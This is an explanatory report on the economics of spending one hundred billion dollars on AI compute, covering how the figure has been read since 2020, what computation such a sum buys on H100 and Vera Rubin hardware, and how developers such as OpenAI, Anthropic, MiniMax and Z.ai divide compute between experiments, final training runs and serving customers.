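# Spending One Hundred Billion Dollars on AI Compute: Feasibility, Results and Justification

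## What the hundred billion dollars could refer to

General AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The companies trying to build it buy large amounts of computing power, meaning specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. Since 2020, forecasters, executives and journalists have repeatedly cited a figure of a hundred billion dollars for this spending. Could a developer spend that much? What would it get, and would the result be worth the price?

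People have used the figure of one hundred billion dollars for at least four things: the cost of the computation that produces a single model, the price of one very large machine, one company's computing bill for a year, and the total for a building programme that lasts several years. A sum that is out of reach under one reading may already be committed under another, and forecasts that sound alike can differ by close to a factor of ten.

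### Training, inference and why developers buy computation

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that finds good values for them. In the basic case, chips run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Running the trained model to answer requests or do tasks is called inference. A company trains a given model once but pays for inference as long as anyone uses it.

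The final training run is the computation that produces the model a company releases. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to test designs and data mixtures. R&D compute includes both these experiments and the final runs.

All of this happens on clusters, which are sets of chips, now often many thousands, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one model at the same time. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, together with the power supply and cooling. A data centre can hold several clusters, and a cluster can span several buildings, but press reports tend to use "cluster", "data centre" and "supercomputer" interchangeably.

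In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the usual reason for buying so much computation: with more computation and more data, even fairly simple algorithms produce systems that get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. He said researchers first measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. Scaling laws are the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow. Amodei's company raises money on the strength of this claim, but the history of the field lends it some independent support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in 2022 that researchers had proposed many of the successful designs decades earlier, and that these became competitive only when there was enough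 computation to run them.

### Units of computation and of cost

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the following years, has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a single H100 at full speed would need roughly ten years to repeat that run. Real runs achieve only a fraction of the theoretical speed, and this fraction is called the utilisation. Because developers own many kinds of chips, analysts express their combined computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

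Builders describe the size of their largest sites in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The power available to a site limits how many chips it can run.

For the money, the distinction that matters most is between capital cost and amortised cost. Capital cost is what the owner pays at the start to buy the chips and build the cluster. Amortised cost is the part of that price charged to one use, in proportion to the share of the hardware's life that the use takes up. Ben Cottier, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), wrote the simplest version as a formula:

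*amortised hardware cost = (training time ÷ hardware lifetime) × number of chips × price per chip*

Electricity adds to the hardware cost. In Cottier's example, training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, which at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $167,000, or roughly a fifth of the hardware cost. The formula leaves out salaries and the switches and cables between the chips.

### What each reading implies

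Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $100 billion and replaces it after two years, the lifetime Cottier assumed. A final training run that occupies the whole cluster for three months uses an eighth of the hardware's life, so its amortised cost is $12.5 billion before electricity. For a single final run to cost $100 billion on the same terms, the cluster would have to cost $800 billion. The exact ratio depends on the length of the run and the life of the chips, but a "$100 billion training run" is always a much larger undertaking than a "$100 billion cluster" unless the developer discards the cluster after the run.

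The hundred billion dollars could also be one developer's yearly compute bill. This covers experiments, final runs and inference for customers, so only part of it goes into any one model. Spending on this scale can bankrupt a company, because the company has to commit to chips and data centres before it knows what it will earn. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei gave this risk as his reason for spending less aggressively than others. He thought that models amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive within one or two years, but he was much less sure how many years later the revenue would follow, and a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the firm.

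The sum is easiest to reach if it means the total for a multi-year programme. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year. In another article, Fortune put the infrastructure deals that OpenAI alone had signed at more than $1 trillion. Such deals are promises to pay over many years, and a company may renegotiate them or fail to pay (Amodei called such announcements "kind of frothy"). Still, a hundred-billion-dollar programme is no longer unthinkable, though spending that much on a final training run would be much harder.

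### The figure from 2020 to 2024

In the first argument that shaped this debate, a hundred billion dollars was the budget a developer could draw on. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, estimated that training GPT-3 cost $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour. By his rough count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, a combined total he rounded down to $100 billion a year. A successor a hundred times larger would cost $1 billion, only 1% of that total. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, whose technology was much further from market.

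Jones uses "overhang" to mean that people have had the means to build a transformative system for some time without noticing. He thought GPT-3 would make them notice, and predicted projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". He then openly speculated that if a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 clearly outperformed people across a wide range of economic work, spending per model could in theory rise to $1 trillion, which he compared with the share of GDP spent on the Apollo programme. A single model costing $100 billion to train falls within that range. But he doubted that existing markets could supply $1 trillion, and he listed obstacles besides money. The chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply.

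The projects did not appear when Jones had expected. Nine months later, in a comment under the post, he called it "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He now thought that a hundredfold increase within eighteen months of the post was very unlikely, though a tenfold one was still possible. He said he had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was typical when it was an outlier. He did not withdraw the claim that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but said that "just convincing the people with those budgets" had turned out to be much harder than he thought.

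Another commenter, the essayist Gwern, had argued when the post was new that Google's laboratories had the money but did not believe that scaling up simple methods would lead to general AI, while OpenAI believed it but was short of money. Two years later, Gwern judged that both of Google's laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling. If that is right, doubts about scaling held spending back in 2020, and such doubts can change much faster than a company's finances.

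In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" system, one with as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution. The model explicitly includes how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra capped this spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, guided by past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She warned that her particular numbers were "very much in flux".

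In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described the path to that cap. Spending on a single run starts at about $1 billion, which she already thought a little low, and doubles every couple of years until it reaches 1% of GDP around 2050. The cap would then be something like $800 billion and still rising with the economy. If spending starts at $1 billion in the mid-2020s and doubles every two to two and a half years, it passes $100 billion around 2040. The path was conditional on developers believing they had a good shot at something extraordinary. Some critics told her that the cap was far too high, and others that it was far below what it would be rational to pay for such a system. She agreed that a better version would look at where a firm could borrow, how much lenders would approve and how much of the profit it would keep.

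Cotra also modeled what would happen if developers were immediately willing to spend $100 billion on one training run instead of $1 billion. The probability of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. It stayed low despite the hundredfold increase in spending because her estimates of how much computation such a system needs ranged over about 22 orders of magnitude.

Her spending projection has held up better than the rest of the model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged that she was pretty close on willingness to spend; her large error was in how fast algorithms improve. But even a moderate difference in the growth rate of spending moves the date of a hundred-billion-dollar run by years. A sum growing 40% a year takes almost fourteen years to grow a hundredfold, while one growing 70% a year takes less than nine.

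Cottier estimated when training costs would reach Cotra's threshold of 1% of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021. He counted only the amortised hardware cost of the final training run and found that, across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, it had roughly tripled every year. The most expensive was Minerva, a Google model for mathematical problems, at $3.27 million. If the trend continued from there, a run would cost $233 billion in 2032. The cost of the largest systems since 2015 had risen more slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and at that rate the threshold would be reached in 2047. Cottier's best guess, which relied partly on intuition, was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. By the same arithmetic, a $100 billion run would come in late 2031 on the fast trend and around 2037 on his best guess.

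These dates depend on every accounting choice behind the starting figure. Cottier's method gives a cost of $0.7 million to $1.1 million for GPT-3's training run, while Jones estimated $5 million. Most of the difference arises because Jones wrote off the chips over one year rather than Cottier's two, and assumed that they ran more slowly. Cottier warned that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

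By the spring of 2024, the projected date had moved closer. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported an Epoch AI projection that the hardware cost of training the most expensive model would reach $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, objected that "the capabilities need to be quite good" before anyone spends 1% of GDP on a single run.

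In March 2024 the hundred billion dollars, until then a projection from a trend, became the possible cost of a planned project. Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (2024) that executives of the two companies were drawing up plans for a data centre project containing a supercomputer with millions of specialised chips. It could cost as much as $100 billion, a hundred times more than some of the biggest data centres then running, and Microsoft would probably finance it. Here the figure refers to the capital cost of one cluster and its electricity and buildings. It came from two unnamed people, one who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one who had seen some of Microsoft's early estimates.

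According to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project* (2024), the same plan could cost more than $115 billion over several years, more than three times Microsoft's capital spending of the previous year. Stargate was the last of its five phases and would launch in 2028. The machine before it, due around 2026, would cost up to $10 billion, as The Decoder noted, and whether Stargate went ahead would depend in part on OpenAI making its models significantly more capable. Because each machine would cost about ten times the last, Stargate alone would cost nearly as much as the whole plan.

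Amodei's forecasts from the same period were at first about training runs. Meyer recalled that in August 2023 Amodei expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025. In a mid-2024 podcast interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, Amodei said current models cost $100 million and some of those in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected the cost to rise to "ten or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. This prediction is loose because its range spans a factor of ten, and ITPro presented it as a prediction about the next decade.

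In November 2024 Amodei gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a similar forecast, but it began with the cost of a model and ended with the price of a cluster. As quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he started with models that cost about $1 billion, gave figures of a few billion for 2025 and more than $10 billion for 2026, and said that frontier companies had the ambition "to build $100 billion dollar clusters" in 2027. If a final run takes three months of a cluster's two-year life, a $100 billion cluster supports a run of about $12.5 billion, an eighth of the upper end of the earlier forecast for the same year.

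## How much computation the money buys

At 2025 prices, a developer that bought a $100 billion cluster and trained one model on it for 100 days could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is almost 600 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. With the chips that began shipping in 2026, the same money buys nearly three times as much. If the $100 billion is the amortised cost of the run instead of the price of the cluster, it buys about fifteen times as much.

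### From dollars to FLOP

The conversion is a single multiplication:

*training FLOP = budget × share spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × number-format factor × seconds × utilisation*

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) gave a value for every input in their calculation of what a government project could afford. They assumed that 80% of the money goes on computing hardware. They used the H100's speed per dollar, 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, which works out at about $45,000 per chip. Epoch AI gives $26,000 to $30,000 for the H100 alone, so the $45,000 presumably includes part of the server's cost.

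The number-format factor reflects how many binary digits, or bits, a chip uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Developers used to train in 16-bit arithmetic, but most frontier runs now appear to use 8-bit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates. Berg and Ho therefore doubled the speed.

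| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | | $100 billion |
| Share spent on chips | 0.8 | $80 billion |
| Speed per dollar, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Number-format factor, 8-bit | 2 | 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Length of run | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 3.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so a larger run has probably taken place since. The run on the hundred-billion-dollar cluster would be 24 times as large as Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since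 2020. At that rate, a run of this size would come about two years after Grok 4, in the middle of 2027.

### A check against a real site

Amazon built a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and equipped it with Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in October 2026 the campus held about 818,000 H100-equivalents, drew up to 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment and had cost $39.3 billion. At the same ratios, $100 billion buys 2.1 million H100-equivalents drawing up to 2.6 gigawatts, or roughly 3 gigawatts with cooling and losses in the power supply. The ratio of computation to cost was similar in March, when the site had 686,000 H100-equivalents for $34.5 billion.

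That would be more than the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for all its research and customers (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). It would also be more than the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 1.5 million.

A cluster of 2.1 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, performs 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is within a fifth of the first result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the $39.3 billion cost estimate has no outside support. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the site's power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It uses the same rate whatever chips a site contains. The chip count has some outside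 support from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the estimate for that date.

That rate may be far too high for Trainium2, because Amazon pays its manufacturing partners for the chips and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. In a separate estimate of chip prices, Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on Trainium2 buys 4.4 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. At that price, all the chips at New Carlisle would have cost about $5 billion, while the standard rate allots $27 billion to servers and networks. The network and the other server parts probably don't account for the whole difference. New Carlisle is therefore a good check on how many chips fit into a gigawatt, but it is a poor guide to their cost. Anthropic also doesn't automatically get the saving, since it rents the chips from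 Amazon, which sets the rent.

### The same sum at late-2026 prices

A new hundred-billion-dollar cluster would use newer chips than the H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, comes as a rack of 72 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, one rack performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, as much as 637 H100s.

Estimates of the price of a Vera Rubin rack have risen during the year. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected the largest buyers to pay about $7.8 million a rack, against $4 million for the previous model, the GB300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Memory makes up a quarter of the new price. It costs more than five times as much per rack as before, partly because the new rack holds more of it. The broker Bernstein later estimated a price of $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera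 Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expected one type of memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and Nvidia to pass the increase on to buyers.

Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles such racks, also used a price of $9.1 million per rack. He said a one-gigawatt site needs 3,557 racks and costs up to $47 billion, as Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that site price, $100 billion buys 2.1 gigawatts and about 7,600 racks, equivalent to 4.8 million H100s. A 100-day run at 40% utilisation would provide 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3.7 × 10²⁸ at Morgan Stanley's price per rack. These prices are forecasts by banks and a supplier for equipment that has only begun to ship, and a buyer of 7,600 racks would negotiate on price.

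Almost all of the gain over the H100 depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin rack performs only 0.288 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed. A developer training in 16-bit would get 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the Rubin cluster, less than 25% more than the 6.1 × 10²⁷ from the H100 cluster. Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training format that is twice as fast as 8-bit. It would raise the total to 6.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if developers can train large models in it without losing quality.

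The improvement over the previous generation, Blackwell, is smaller. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. A Rubin rack is therefore 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell GB300 rack, and at Morgan Stanley's prices it costs almost twice as much, so a dollar buys about 1.8 times the speed. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many chips, which implies a similar gain per dollar after adjusting for the higher price per chip.

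For inference the gain can be much larger. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) ran DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, on early Vera Rubin samples and measured five times the performance per dollar of the GB200, a slightly older rack than the GB300. Specification sheets give peak arithmetic speed, but inference is often limited by how fast data can be read from memory.

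The cost of a gigawatt has risen along with the speed of the chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported that in late 2025 Bernstein put it at $35 billion and Nvidia at $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's figure was already based on later generations of chips, and Liu's figure of $47 billion suggests that it was.

### The price of a cluster and the cost of a run

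If the hardware lasts four years, instead of the two that Cottier assumed in 2023, a 100-day run uses about 7% of its life. The run's amortised cost on a $100 billion cluster is then about $7 billion.

GPT-4 shows the same gap on a smaller scale. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the final training run, including electricity, was $40 million. Across the models studied, the purchase price of the hardware was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

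They also amortised in a more economic way. Most chips do not wear out quickly. They lose value because better ones appear, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run with the value that its hardware lost while the run lasted:

*amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × r × ln 10*

Here *r* is the yearly improvement in price-performance, measured in powers of ten. They set it at 0.14, so a dollar buys 38% more speed each year and a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year. For 100 days on new hardware, the formula gives 8.8% of the purchase price. With the faster improvement of recent years, about 49% a year, it gives 10.9%. Applying these percentages to the entire $100 billion puts the cost of the run between $9 billion and $11 billion, which overstates the loss because buildings keep their value longer. The choice of method changes the answer by a few billion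 dollars but doesn't affect the main point.

A run with an amortised cost of $100 billion could use about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 2025 hardware that lasts four years. That is fifteen times as much computation as a $100 billion cluster performs in 100 days. Finishing the $100 billion run in 100 days would therefore take a cluster worth close to $1.5 trillion.

The two readings also correspond to training runs that are years apart. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would reach $7 billion in early 2029 and $100 billion in early 2032. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which would move the dates to spring 2027 and mid-2029.

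News reports often price capacity by the gigawatt without saying what the price includes. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) explained how the reported price of the same gigawatt of Nvidia hardware can range from $10 billion to $60 billion. The last column below shows how many gigawatts $100 billion would buy at those prices.

| What the money pays for | Price of one gigawatt | What $100 billion buys |
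|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | $10 billion | 10 gigawatts |
| One year's use of a complete site | $10 billion | 10 gigawatts for a year |
| Servers and network | $30 billion | 3.3 gigawatts |
| Complete site | $45 billion | 2.2 gigawatts |
| Five-year contract with a cloud provider | $60 billion | 1.7 gigawatts for five years |

The amount of computing capacity that $100 billion buys for a year depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre full of Blackwell chips costs $8.5 billion a year, including interest, electricity and taxes. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A developer spending $100 billion a year on compute could therefore be running between just under 8 and about 14 gigawatts.

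### What the same sum buys in later years

Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. The estimate weights each chip by how much money buyers spent on it. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell. A buyer who spent $100 billion in mid-2024 would have got about half the performance that the same money bought a year later.

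Older estimates are lower. Cottier and colleagues used 38%, from data on 32-bit arithmetic, and Berg and Ho assumed 30%. The table applies all of these rates to the H100 cluster run and the two higher ones to the Rubin cluster run.

| Starting point | Yearly gain | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 2025 prices | 30% | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 at 2025 prices | 38% | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 6.1 × 10²⁸ |
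| H100 at 2025 prices | 49% | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0 × 10²⁸ | 8.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Vera Rubin at 2026 prices | 38% | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Vera Rubin at 2026 prices | 49% | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

The Rubin rows are the better guide, because the H100 was already an old chip in 2025 and gave less computation per dollar than Blackwell. In those rows, $100 billion spent on a cluster in 2030 buys a run of 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is nearly as much as a run with an *amortised* cost of $100 billion would have delivered on H100s in 2025.

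The 49% trend is uncertain, partly because the data stop at the end of 2025, before memory prices pushed up the cost of Rubin. The step from GB300 to Rubin is still roughly on the trend, with 1.8 times the speed per dollar in about a year and a half, but only in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits, so it fully counts gains in shorter formats that don't speed up a 16-bit run.

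The planned extension of New Carlisle suggests that computation may get cheaper over the next few years. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.75 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, after Amazon adds a newer generation of its chip. The extension costs about $36,000 per H100-equivalent at the standard rate, compared with $48,000 for the existing site.

Cheaper computation accounts for only a small part of the growth in the size of training runs. If runs grow fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, spending has to rise about 3.4-fold a year, unless the runs also get longer.

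### Which inputs matter most

Because the formula is a product, a 10% error in any input changes the result by 10%. Some inputs have wider plausible ranges than others.

The share of the money spent on chips hardly matters. Berg and Ho put it at 80%, and it is a little under 70% in both Epoch AI's standard rate and Liu's figures for Rubin. Utilisation matters somewhat more, since a drop from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the computation. A developer can also run the same cluster for 200 days instead of 100, which doubles the FLOP for no extra capital. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This approach has a limit, because a developer locked into a very long run cannot use the better chips and methods that appear in the meantime. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027, according to Epoch AI.

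The number format has a much wider range. On Rubin, the step from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic multiplies the result by almost nine.

How much computation the money buys also depends a good deal on who makes the chips. In Epoch AI's price data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivers only 2.3 times. The comparison favors Google and Amazon because it values their chips at what they pay to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay. But a developer inside Google does pay close to the lower price, so $100 billion of capital may buy it considerably more computation than any of the estimates above. The saving applies only to the chips, and the buildings cost the same.

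### Renting, and buying in a shortage

Most developers do not own their clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, and renting costs more per FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the same training runs cost about twice as much at cloud rates as on owned hardware. They thought cloud rates overstated what developers pay, since large developers either own their hardware or have private agreements.

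Prices in 2026 show a similar gap. At New Carlisle's ratio, an H100-equivalent costs $48,000, or about $1.40 an hour over a four-year life, excluding electricity. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The gap is wider for newer chips. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an analysis on a venture capital firm's site, used purchase orders for GB300 racks at just under $5 million each, a quarter more than Morgan Stanley's figure for the largest buyers. It calculated that an owner breaks even at $2.56 per chip-hour if customers use the chips 90% of the time, $2.88 at 80% and $3.84 at 60%. The index in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental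 price of the B300, a chip of the same generation, at $10.85 an hour at the end of November. A developer that signs a multi-year contract pays much less, but one that needs more chips at short notice may have to pay that price.

Shortages can reverse the usual fall in the price of old chips. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent of an H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in September 2026, because companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to the four-year-old model. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The EconoTimes index for another Blackwell chip, the B200, rose that same week, so the indexes are a rough guide at best. Still, a 20% swing in a month is more than half the gain from a typical year of chip progress, by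 the older estimates.

None of these rental prices would hold for a buyer spending $100 billion on one run. At $2.74 an hour, the money pays for 36 billion H100-hours, enough for about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. To use those hours in 100 days, the developer would have to rent 15 million H100s at once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million H100s to all its customers by the end of 2025.

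## How a development budget divides between experiments, final training and service

A developer's largest training run uses only part of its computing budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing. The final training run of GPT-4.5, the largest model it trained that year, cost about $400 million, or 6% of the total. About a quarter of the total went to serving customers, and nearly all the rest went to other research and development, mainly experiments.

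### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI did not publish these figures, but The Information and The New York Times described documents it gave investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research computing costs in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years instead, the total would be $7 billion.

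The documents also contained projections for the last quarter of the year, so even the reported part is not final. The total is at least plausible, because OpenAI lost heavily on revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and so must have had costs well above $4 billion. The inference figure excludes whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

The $400 million for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machine than about the amount of arithmetic, so it multiplied three quantities:

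| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster | 40,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Rent per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At the geometric midpoint of each range, about 63,000 chips run for 122 days at $2.12 per chip per hour, which costs $390 million. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the cost is probably between $200 million and $750 million.

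A second estimate of the same run fits badly with the first. Epoch AI's list of very large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure marked as imprecise. At 40% utilisation, the middle values for the cluster imply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as much. Either the run used fewer chips for less time, or the chips ran far below their usual efficiency, or the FLOP figure is too low. The cost estimate is better supported, but an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

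OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and its first reasoning models in this period. The final training runs for these models and GPT-4.5 cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion of R&D compute. Even if the true cost was twice that, about four-fifths of the R&D compute went to other work.

### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic on press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models that year, which Epoch AI took to be all of its R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated inference spending indirectly, from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on the direct cost of providing the service, and Epoch AI treated all of it as inference. Some of it may have been for customer support or payment fees, in which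 case inference cost a little less.

On these numbers Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, 60% of it on R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the company's later share-listing documents that it spent $2.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If spending grew steadily between the two, it was about $4.6 billion in the second half of 2025 and $6.9 billion for the full year. That is close to Epoch AI's total and supports it, but it does not test the R&D share.

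The listing documents also give a newer split, in which most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Inference therefore took a smaller share than in 2025, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold from a year earlier.

R&D's share of OpenAI's computing moved the other way, falling from about 74% in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer's split can evidently change a lot in a year, depending on how many customers it has and how much they use the models.

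Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how much of its R&D compute goes into final training runs. Outsiders have estimated OpenAI's share from the models it released. There is no comparable estimate for Anthropic, although the company has commented on the cost of a few individual models.

### Two Chinese developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller companies, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the training computation fairly well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two figures. They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for the computation months before the release. They converted the computation into money with this formula:

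*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

For most models they used the speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $2.2 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges.

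| Developer | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the Hailuo experiments. The total itself is also in some doubt. It is $141 million for the four quarters from late 2024, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025 alone, and these figures cannot both be right. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid to outside computing services, and counting its own machines would push its final-run share below 12.3%.

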